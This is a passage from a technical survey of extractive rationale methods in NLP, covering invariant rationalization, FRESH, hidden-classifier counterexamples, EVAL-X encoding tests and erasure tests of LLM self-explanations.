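Words about taste can give the predictor real information about a smell rating, but they concern the wrong thing.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) tries to exclude such words by comparing environments, groups of texts in which accidental correlations differ in strength. A good rationale Z should predict the label Y equally well whether or not one knows the environment E:

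H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

Suppose taste and smell ratings agree in 90% of reviews from one website and 60% from another, each site supplies half of the reviews, and the labels are balanced. The ratings then agree in 75% of reviews overall, so a predictor given only the text about taste is left with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about smell. Giving it the source as well lowers this to 0.72 bits, which shows that the link between taste and smell varies between websites. If the predictor is given a sentence about smell instead, adding the source should not lower its uncertainty.

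One predictor receives the rationale and the environment, another receives only the rationale, and the selector learns to reduce the gap between their losses. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies this approach to classifiers of toxic language.

The method works only if the unwanted correlation varies between environments. If taste predicted smell equally well on both websites, the constraint would exclude nothing. The method also can't prevent leakage, because a code in which a full stop means "positive" works equally well in every environment.

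Other researchers have replaced the mutual information criterion. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 method that uses the size of the network's final internal representation instead of the usual prediction loss.

### Correlations created by selection

Invariance methods look for misleading correlations in the data. Liu and colleagues argue that selection can create such correlations even when the data contain none. A full stop may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector keeps it more often in positive reviews, it becomes correlated with the positive label in the rationales. The predictor learns this correlation, and training then pushes the selector to strengthen it. Liu and colleagues consider this the common cause of the punctuation codes and the degeneration described in earlier papers.

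To demonstrate the problem, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the aroma labels of the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the researchers conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment.

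However, the 58% may be too low, because the fragments were unlike anything the full-text classifier was trained on. The predictor trained on fragments also did much worse on new reviews, where any stable link between selection and label should have held. The 95% therefore probably reflects overfitting to the training reviews. The experiment is still good evidence that a predictor can fit useless selections during training, which is how degeneration begins.

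Their remedy, called A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to select words that produce the wrong prediction.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, while the predictor also learns to give each class an equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

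The attacker might also select genuine evidence, such as a compliment in a negative review. Liu and colleagues calculate how this would affect the predictor. If a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative reviews contain some positive evidence, the predictor should settle on this probability of "positive":

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

The result is about 0.94 for "excellent", with shares of 40% and 5%. The result is 0.75 or higher whenever the evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

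The same formula gives 0.75 for a full stop that appears in every review. By this calculation, the predictor would still classify reviews correctly from the punctuation code, but with less confidence than it has from "excellent". The attacker therefore creates an incentive to select genuine evidence but does not rule out the code.

The table shows token F1 with about 10% of each text selected.

| Label | 2016 design | 2016 design with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
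|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The attacker also improved both models on beer reviews when they kept about 20% or 30% of the text, so token F1 rose in all 24 comparisons. Every text experiment used the same random seed, and results on beer reviews can vary widely between seeds, so the size of any single gain is unreliable. Still, such consistent gains are unlikely to be pure luck.

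These networks were small recurrent ones. Using BERT, a stronger language model, didn't produce rationales closer to people's. With BERT, the attacker raised FR's token F1 on appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, still far below the 57.7 in the table. The large language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the labels, scored 60.2 on appearance, 59.8 on aroma and 50.4 on palate, but with no limit on the length of its rationales.

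### Leakage that overlap scores miss

Most of the evidence for these remedies is overlap between rationales and human highlights on beer and hotel reviews. A rationale that contains only a comma would score badly on this measure, but a less obvious code could score very well. Suppose a selector always keeps the sentence that people marked, but drops its final full stop when the review is negative. The overlap would be almost perfect, but the predictor could ignore the words and check only for the full stop.

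The beer data make leakage even harder to detect because almost all the reviews with highlights are positive. The data used by Liu and colleagues have 923 positive and 13 negative reviews for appearance, 848 and 29 for aroma, and 785 and 20 for palate. A selector could keep the right sentence in positive reviews and meaningless words in negative ones, and the predictor could then classify every review by whether the rationale made sense. The selector's average overlap with the highlights for appearance would hardly change. The hotel data are balanced but have only 200 highlighted reviews for each label.

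The attacker provides a more direct test, because it searches for words that the predictor misclassifies. Liu and colleagues trained one alongside the 2016 design without training the predictor on the attacks, and it changed the predicted class in a very high share of beer reviews. When they also trained the predictor on the attacks, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, as expected if its words no longer favoured either class. This drop is better evidence against punctuation codes than a gain in token F1. But the attacker searches only for the kind of weakness that the predictor was trained to resist. It can also succeed by finding a genuine compliment in a negative review, so a high success rate doesn't prove that a model leaks.

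## How much accuracy is lost when selector and predictor are trained separately?

Degeneration happens because a selector and a predictor adapt to each other's mistakes. FRESH, the select-then-predict model by Jain and colleagues, prevents this by training its parts one after the other, but the selector then never learns which words help the predictor. On five datasets, the best versions of FRESH scored 1 to 9 F1 points below a model that used the full text.

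Training has three steps:

1. Train a classifier, the support model, on full texts and their labels. Use an attribution method to score every token.
2. Cut each text to a fixed share of its tokens, keeping either the highest-scoring tokens (top-k) or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the extracts and the original labels.

Suppose a review reads "The plot is dull and the acting is even worse", and the limit is 20%, or two words. Top-k might keep "dull" and "worse", while the span rule might keep "even worse". The predictor then learns to classify this extract as negative.

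Jain and colleagues tested gradients and attention as sources of scores. They set the limit to the average length of the human highlights, rounded to the nearest 10%, and used 20% for datasets without highlights.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the support model, because FRESH discards that model's prediction. If the support model had actually relied on "plot", "dull" and "worse" would be an unfaithful rationale for its output. But the rationale accompanies the predictor's output, and the predictor would still have received only those two words. Poor scores can therefore make the predictor less accurate, but words outside the rationale still can't influence it.

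The table shows F1 averaged over the classes. For each model, it reports the better of the top-k and span results. For FRESH, it also uses whichever source of scores gave the better result.

| Dataset | Share kept | Tokens kept (approx.) | Full text | FRESH | 2016 design | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
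| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 35 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 220 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC | 20% | 60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The loss is largest on SST, where the predictor has to classify a sentence from about three words. AGNews texts are also short, but accuracy drops by only 3 points when the predictor sees six words, probably because a single name can reveal that a story is about sport.

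The choice of scores also mattered. On SST, attention gave an F1 of 0.81 and gradients at most 0.70, but on MultiRC gradients did better by 4 points. Picking the best of four versions makes FRESH look slightly better than choosing one in advance would.

### Was the comparison with joint training fair?

FRESH beat both jointly trained models on every dataset except AGNews, where the 2016 design by Lei and colleagues was one point ahead. But the jointly trained selectors tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selectors' rationales to the required length at test time. A predictor trained on whole reviews would then have received less than a third of each one. FRESH's predictor had no such mismatch between training and testing, which may explain some of its advantage.

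The jointly trained models' scores also varied widely between runs. On SST, runs of the 2016 design with top-k selection ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The best jointly trained run beat all of those FRESH runs, but a given run could not be relied on to do as well. The 2016 design also required searching over 20 settings of its penalties, and searching again whenever the target length changed. FRESH has no such penalties to tune, but it requires training more than one model.

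FRESH can also use human highlights. A tagger trained to predict which tokens the length rule would keep can replace the rule, and human highlights can be added to its training data. The tagger alone didn't improve the results. Adding highlights raised FRESH's F1 slightly on Evidence Inference. The 2016 design, which had more room to improve there, gained considerably. Highlights helped neither model on MultiRC.

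### What people could predict from the extracts

Jain and colleagues also replaced the predictor with people. Three crowd workers labelled each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC answers from an extract alone, and the majority label was taken as the human prediction. The workers also rated how easy the extracts were to read, from 1 to 5.

| Extract | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: readability |
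|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, span | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| 2016 design, span | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Random span | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

A random span was enough to label 84% of film reviews correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. FRESH's spans were enough for only eight more reviews out of 100. The reviews apparently contain so many clues to the verdict that almost any long passage reveals it. The predictor's F1 of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that FRESH found the most important words, especially since the main results don't include a predictor trained on random spans.

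On MultiRC, FRESH's spans helped people only slightly more than random spans and far less than human highlights. Yet the predictor's F1 was just one point below that of the full-text model. The full-text model itself scored only 0.68, so an extract could omit a lot of evidence that people need without making the predictor much worse.

### Selectors trained on human highlights

If human highlights are available, the selector can learn from them directly. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) did this in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* with the original Evidence Inference data, in which articles average about 4,200 words. One network learned from doctors' highlights which sentences contain evidence, and a second, independent network predicted the trial's result from those sentences.

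| What the neural model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentences chosen by the selector | 0.417 |
| The question without the article | 0.472 |
| The full article, with attention trained on highlights | 0.520 |
| The evidence that doctors had marked | 0.739 |

The pipeline did worse than a model that read only the question, which names the two treatments and the outcome. A model can make use of the question alone because some kinds of treatment are more likely than others to produce a significant result. But the same kind of model did much better with the right passages than with the full article. The pipeline's errors in finding those passages more than cancelled the benefit of a shorter text.

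A stronger language model removed most of this loss. DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, used a version of RoBERTa pretrained on scientific papers for both stages and passed only the highest-scoring sentence to the predictor. F1 was 0.780, compared with 0.851 when the predictor received a passage marked by a doctor, so imperfect selection lowered F1 by about 7 points. The study had no full-text model of similar strength, so the total accuracy lost by using an extract is unknown.

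The selector needed the question to find the right sentence, because one article can report many outcomes. Without the question, F1 fell to 0.510. When the predictor received a marked sentence but no question, it still reached 0.797.

These predictors were trained only on human-marked evidence, so their training data didn't include the selector's mistakes. FRESH's predictor trains on the same kind of extracts it receives at test time, mistakes included. This might make FRESH more tolerant of poor selections, though none of these experiments isolates the effect.

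### One sentence at a time

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoid both human highlights and a separate selector. Their model uses one BERT network to solve the task from each sentence in turn, as if the rest of the document didn't exist. The network gives every class a score, and the highest score for a sentence serves as its confidence c. Training minimises the sum of the losses ℓ from all the sentences, weighted by confidence:

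total loss = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the sentence with the highest confidence. Suppose a document has three sentences with confidences of 3, 1 and 0, and τ is 1. The weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first sentence makes the answer clear and has a loss of 0.10, while the others are uninformative and have losses of 0.69, the weighted loss is 0.19. With equal weights it would be 0.49. Training therefore pushes the network to assign high confidence to useful sentences and low confidence to the rest. The weights must add up to one, so the network can't lower the loss by reducing all of them at once.

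At test time, the model predicts from the sentence with the highest confidence and uses that sentence as its rationale. The table compares the model's F1 with that of BERT-to-BERT, the *ERASER* pipeline whose selector learns from human highlights.

| Dataset | Full-text BERT | One sentence, labels only | One sentence, with human highlights | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 87.7 |
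| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 63.3 |
| Movie Reviews | 90.1 | 53.3 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

On FEVER, showing the predictor only one sentence barely reduces accuracy. Most claims need only one sentence to confirm or refute them, and a document rarely contains evidence for both answers.

Film reviews often contain sentences that conflict with their overall verdict. A critic may praise the actors for four sentences and then call the film a failure. During training, the model has to label each of those compliments "negative" or learn to be unsure about them, and both make it worse at recognising praise. On the validation data, it correctly identified 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. FRESH lost one point on the same dataset when it kept 30% of each review, so longer extracts can work for these reviews. A single sentence is too little unless human highlights teach the model which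 sentences express the overall verdict.

The MultiRC result is odd because every question is supposed to require several sentences. Glockner and colleagues sorted the 4,848 test items by how many of three single-sentence models had solved them. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 items that all three had solved and 11.8 on the 641 that none had solved. The full-text model thus mostly succeeded and failed on the same items as models that saw one sentence.

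Both kinds of model probably relied on shortcuts. When the single-sentence model judged an answer true, it had usually selected a sentence that shared many words with that answer. Even a logistic regression that used only word overlap had an F1 of 58.1. A small loss can therefore mean that the full-text model wasn't combining sentences, which would also explain why FRESH lost so little on MultiRC.

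Very short texts are different because they contain few redundant words to discard. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report an F1 of 0.733 for BERT-to-BERT and 0.960 for a full-text model. The two models differ in design, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but the relationship between two sentences can easily depend on a word that the selector drops.

### Pipelines with large language models

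A model that makes better use of a full text may have more to lose from an extract. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro either a whole document or only the evidence that people had marked. The prompts included two solved examples per class, and each test used 300 items. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | GPT-4: whole text | GPT-4: marked evidence | Gemini: whole text | Gemini: marked evidence |
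|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893 | 0.827 | 0.892 | 0.797 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.820 | 0.890 |
| WikiAttack | 0.777 | 0.917 | 0.703 | 0.901 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.733 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.863 |

On MultiRC, both models lost between 6 and 10 points. In the experiments by Carton and colleagues, however, BERT was more accurate with human highlights than with full texts, probably because distracting sentences had been removed. GPT-4 had less trouble with distractions but lost useful context. Its accuracy was 0.887 when it received the marked evidence together with the whole document, so the loss came from removing the surrounding text.

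Accuracy rose on the other four datasets, but some of these gains are suspect. WikiAttack has no highlights for harmless comments, so an empty extract reveals the label. The same may be true of SciFact abstracts that contain no information about a claim. The gains on Evidence Inference are more convincing, because its articles are long and every answer has marked evidence. But the people who marked that evidence already knew which answer it had to support, and a real selector does not.

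Language models can also select evidence, but their quotations need checking. When Elbakian and Carton asked GPT-4 Turbo for evidence before its answer, it returned no quotation that exactly matched the article in 40% of Evidence Inference items. Gemini returned none in 25%. The citation-checking system in *Understanding before verifying* (2026) matches each returned sentence to a sentence in the cited paper and discards the fewer than 0.1% that fail three kinds of matching. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) avoids generated quotations in its main design by representing the claim and the paper's passages as vectors and selecting the passages most similar to the claim.

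Extracts can still be too long when the selector is a language model. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) asked a model to extract the relevant passages from Wikipedia articles, and the model marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases on one collection and 70% on another. A predictor would lose little accuracy with such extracts, but a reader would learn little about which evidence mattered. *Understanding before verifying* therefore limits its selector to ten sentences per claim, slightly more than the average of about seven that human annotators marked.

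## Does a rationale explain the decision if the predictor sees nothing else?

Suppose a select-then-predict model labels a film review negative and gives "disappointed" as its rationale. As long as the selector keeps choosing that word, rewriting the rest of the review won't change the output, however complex the predictor is. Jain and colleagues call such rationales faithful by construction because of this guarantee.

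But the selector read the whole review, so changing a word outside the rationale may change which words it selects. Jain and colleagues concede that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected", and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses the words it receives. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) likewise points out that a rationale shows which words contribute, but not how the network combines them.

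### Decisions made before the predictor

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a rationale can be faithful in this sense and still mislead. They imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative. In this example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector has learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason, so it classifies the review by "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

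The predictor relies on "disappointed" because the selector passes on that word only after classifying the review as negative. This makes the word as good a sign of the label for the predictor as "Iran" was for the selector. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but a reader of the rationale would think the model had merely misjudged one critical word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this failure a dominant selector.

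They use another term, "Trojan explanation", for a rationale that carries information in a form that readers wouldn't expect. It includes the punctuation codes that can arise in joint training, and they describe three general kinds:

- The positions of the selected words indicate the class, whatever the words are.
- Arbitrary features of the selected text indicate the class, such as commas or the number of capital letters.
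- The selector withholds evidence for every other class, and the predictor falls back on a default.

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether real rationales carry such information by training a separate network to predict a model's decisions from its masks, without any words. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
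|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDb | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Jacovi and Goldberg say that this doesn't prove that the predictors use the positions, only that nothing prevents it. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. A mask is as long as its text, and on AGNews, counts of length, punctuation and capital letters in the full articles alone predicted 41.4% of decisions. The same counts from the rationales predicted between 43.3% and 47.7%.

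A mask that partly predicts the decision doesn't prove that the selector and predictor share a code. Selection without a code could produce such a mask too, for example if critics tend to put praise and complaints in different places. FRESH's masks also predicted the decision better than guessing, although its selector never adapts to its predictor.

### A counterexample with a hidden classifier

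Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model whose rationale certainly doesn't explain its decision. One could build it in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole reviews.
2. Let the selector run this hidden classifier and keep the first word of the review if the prediction is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
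3. Train the predictor to reproduce the hidden classifier's predictions from the selected words.

For "The plot is dull and the acting is worse", the hidden classifier predicts "negative" and the rationale is "The plot". The predictor only has to count the words in the rationale to recover the label, so the model can be as accurate as the hidden classifier. The guarantee holds, because the predictor never saw "dull". But the reasons for the decision are all inside the hidden classifier, which is as hard to understand as any other neural network.

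The hidden classifier could be part of the selector itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single neural selector could learn to imitate the first two steps, and that a flexible selector might learn something similar in ordinary joint training.

As with the punctuation codes, adding a complement predictor wouldn't prevent this. The selector can pass on all the evidence while the predictor still uses only the original cue of one or two words. The longer rationale also makes the problem harder to notice, because it now includes "dull" and "worse".

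Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that looks reasonable without any such additions. The selector keeps the three most positive words in the review if the hidden classifier predicts "positive", and the three most negative if it predicts "negative". It finds them by checking the review against lists of positive and negative words. Readers would probably accept "dull", "tedious" and "worse" as the reason for a negative label. But if the hidden classifier had relied on a score of "3/10", the three adjectives would conceal that.

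FRESH has a similar structure because its importance scores come from a classifier that takes the full text as input. Explaining why it selected "dull" would require explaining those scores, even though FRESH was not designed to pass on a hidden decision.

### Do unstable rationales indicate hidden signals?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can understand a selector from its behaviour. They trained a HardKuma model and a model of the 2016 design on SST sentences with five classes of sentiment. Each model selected about a quarter of the words. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "narrative" for "story". The new word had to be likely in that position according to BERT and listed as a synonym in WordNet, a database of English words.

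Five graduate students checked 100 of these replacements. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91. The analysis covered only replacements that didn't change the model's prediction.

| | HardKuma | 2016 design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original sentences | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
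| Share of selection changes that affected the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

Most of the altered rationales gained or lost only one word. In the 2016 design, that word was usually the replaced one, so the selector may have treated two synonyms differently. In the HardKuma model, most changes affected other words, often five or more positions from the replaced one.

Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of the model's selections before and after a replacement. For 20 new sentence pairs, they had to tell the real selections from mismatched ones. They got 45 of 80 answers right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. With so few answers, their true success rate could plausibly be from 45% to 67%. They may have understood the selector slightly, but they couldn't reliably predict it.

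Zheng and colleagues suggest that unstable selections could serve as subtle cues to the predictor. However, instability is poor evidence of signalling. In the counterexample, the positions of the selected words depend only on the hidden prediction, so replacements that don't change the prediction wouldn't change the positions either. The least informative rationale would therefore look perfectly stable.

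Instability can also have harmless causes. If two words are almost equally useful, a small change elsewhere may decide which one the selector keeps. Zheng and colleagues also treated a word as selected whenever its HardKuma value was above zero, so a tiny shift in that value could count as a change. The experiment is better evidence for their main claim, that people can't treat a rationale as an explanation unless they understand how the selector chose it.

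### EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the best solution for a jointly trained model with a penalty on rationale length is to select at most one feature, such as a word or pixel. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as classes. One feature is enough because the selector can reserve a different position for each class. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor was 96.0% accurate.

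To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. For each training example x with label y, they keep or hide every feature at random with equal probability, giving a random mask z. The evaluator q learns to maximise:

E[log q(y | features of x kept by z)]

With ideal training, the evaluator q gives the true probability of each label for any subset of the features. The training masks are random, so the choice of features carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can't learn a code from it. By contrast, a new predictor trained on the selector's own rationales could learn the code too.

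When EVAL-X received the single pixels that L2X had selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also used random masks to train the predictor in their own select-then-predict model, REAL-X. Accuracy on REAL-X's selections was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, so they contained much more genuine evidence than L2X's.

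EVAL-X would presumably detect Zheng and colleagues' first code as well, because "The plot" doesn't indicate a film's quality. It is worse at detecting when a selector leaves out the reason for its choice. Jethani and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one feature determines which group of other features matters. In one dataset, L2X left out this deciding feature about three quarters of the time, since the predictor could infer it from the group selected. Yet accuracy didn't fall with EVAL-X. It was 68.4%, slightly higher than the 67.1% with L2X's own predictor. The selector in the film example made a similar omission when it used "Iran" without passing it on.

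### Getting past the evaluator with real evidence

Jethani and colleagues used only artificial data and images. Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X on film reviews and found a simple way to defeat it. They calculated how much more often each token occurs in reviews of one class than in reviews of the other. An ordinary classifier predicted the class of a new review from the full text, and the method returned the review's most typical tokens for the predicted class. The method used no information about the classifier except the predicted label, so the tokens can't show how the classifier reached its decision.

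A predictor that knows the method can always recover the label from these tokens, so the whole system matches the full-text classifier's accuracy of 92.5%. The table shows EVAL-X's accuracy on the same tokens, averaged over five evaluators.

| Tokens selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues suggested that a sharp fall in accuracy indicates encoding, and Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X detects the method when it selects one or five tokens but not when it selects ten or more, and with 50 tokens there is little left to detect. The result for ten tokens is close to the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across evaluators, so some evaluators would probably have detected the method.

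Hsia and colleagues' other attack uses the evaluator, EVAL-X. An attacker with access to EVAL-X can search a review for a token that makes it predict the desired class. Without access, the attacker can train imitations of EVAL-X on the same data. They trained four imitations and selected tokens by majority vote. With one token per review, EVAL-X was 84.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for the system under test.

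The first attack succeeds because the tokens are real evidence about the film. If the method selects "excellent" from a positive review, EVAL-X should predict "positive". But EVAL-X's accuracy shows only that the selected words support the label, not that the decision came from them. The attack resembles Zheng and colleagues' selector of sentiment words, which also chooses suitable evidence for a decision already made.

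*Don't be fooled* (2023) distinguishes explanation methods that take the input and a class from those that take only the input, such as REAL-X. Withholding the predicted class from the selector is not necessarily safer, because a neural selector can still predict the class internally from the input, as the counterexample shows.

### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, start from the observation that some explanations predict the label better than their contents should allow. They trace the extra predictive power to a conditional dependence between the label and the selection. For a rationale r, the idea can be written as follows:

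P(label | the text contains r, and the selector chose r) ≠ P(label | the text contains r)

If the probability of a label changes when we learn that the selector chose certain words, the choice carries information that the words themselves don't. Suppose half of all reviews that begin with "The plot" are positive, but a selector keeps these two words only when a perfectly accurate hidden classifier predicts "negative". Once we know the selector chose them, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.50 to 0.

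The definition also covers less obvious cases. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and the classes are equally common. The probability that a review containing the word is positive is then 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. If the selector keeps "excellent" only when the hidden classifier predicts "positive", the probability rises to 1. The rationale therefore encodes the label, though much less than "The plot" does.

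An ideal EVAL-X would give "positive" a probability of 0.89 here. A probability of 0.89 and a probability of 1 both count as correct predictions, so EVAL-X's accuracy doesn't distinguish them. A test based on the definition has to measure how much the selection reveals beyond what the selected words themselves reveal. Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, designed to rank explanations that encode below those that don't. They also found encoding in explanations that a large language model generated.

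Taken literally, the definition of encoding also covers sensible selections. For example, a selector might keep "dull" when the reviewer calls the film dull, but drop it when the reviewer is disagreeing with critics who called it dull. A good selector should do this, but its choice gives the predictor information about surrounding words that the reader of the rationale can't see. Most selectors that use context well will probably encode a little, so how much they encode matters more than whether they do.

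### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. A classifier first predicts from the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same classifier makes the same prediction, and the procedure verifies that it does. The selector can't influence a prediction the classifier has already made, and the method doesn't reduce accuracy. To prepare the classifier for short inputs, they also train it on randomly selected parts of texts.

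They use this approach to ask why a model chose one class rather than another. In one example, a model classified a business story about faulty Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. It correctly predicted "business" from the body of the article alone, without the headline. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error, which gives a developer specific words to investigate.

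The disadvantage is that any word in the text may have influenced the original prediction. If a full-text classifier relies on "Iran" but would also predict "negative" from "disappointed" alone, then "disappointed" passes the check. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this because they claim only that the selected words support the decision, not that the classifier used no other words. Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure relies on the classifier's predictions for texts with missing words, and that these predictions may be arbitrary.

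Keeping the original order requires a selector that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a model that only summarised the text, without access to the task, would be suitable, but they knew of no such model. Without a selector people can understand, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The word "Iran" cannot directly influence the predictor, but the same review of a film about Hawaii might still have received a different label.

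Erasure tests can examine this if they treat the selector and predictor as one system. In the film example, deleting "disappointed" would leave "Iran" in the review, and the selector might pass on another negative word that leads to the same prediction. The system would then have low comprehensiveness, even though its predictor used only the rationale. For a model of the 2016 design on film reviews, Fanconi and colleagues reported a good sufficiency score of 0.058 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.191. The low comprehensiveness could be due to repeated evidence in the reviews or to a selector that relied on words it didn't pass on, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

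## Are the words a large language model highlights for its own answers faithful?

A user can ask a chatbot whether a film review is positive and which words in the review show this. An explanation that a language model gives for its own answer when asked is called a self-explanation. If it consists of words from the review, it is also an extractive rationale. It requires no gradients or separate selector. But the model has access to the whole review, and if it has already answered, it only has to find words that suit the answer. The selector in Zheng and colleagues' counterexample worked this way, classifying a review first and then keeping sentiment words that suited the classification.

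A large language model generates its rationale one token at a time, like any other reply, and its training data contain many examples of the reasons people give for such judgements. The model may also quote words that aren't in the input, a common problem in Elbakian and Carton's tests.

The order of answer and explanation matters too. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. One that comes first can, because the model reads its own words before answering, but it still reads the rest of the text as well. Neither order therefore offers the guarantee of a select-then-predict model, whose predictor receives only the rationale. (The step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering is a different kind of explanation, for which Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define separate tests.)

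### Erasure tests for a chatbot

If the probabilities of the label tokens are available, the scores hardly change. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, measure the influence of a word w on the predicted label ŷ as:

influence of w = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | text with w redacted)

The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when that word is deleted. Many companies, however, give outsiders only the model's text. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) therefore asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and used that number in place of the probability. Because the stated confidence is also a self-report, this test checks one self-report against another.

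Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use only the answers:

1. Ask the model to classify the text.
2. Ask it for the most important words, without which nobody could determine the label.
3. Replace those words with the placeholder "REDACTED".
4. Ask for a classification of the redacted text in a new conversation.

The new conversation is necessary because the model might otherwise respond to its own earlier messages. In a variant, the model writes the redacted text itself. The prompt always mentions that words may be missing and allows the answer "unknown". A self-explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. Doi and colleagues instead count how often the predicted label changes.

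Counting changed answers is cruder than comparing probabilities. If redacting "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.60, the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.39, but the answer is still "negative", so the explanation fails the test. These redaction tests also measure only comprehensiveness. A test of sufficiency would redact everything except the highlighted words and count how often the answer stayed the same.

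### How often the highlighted word matters

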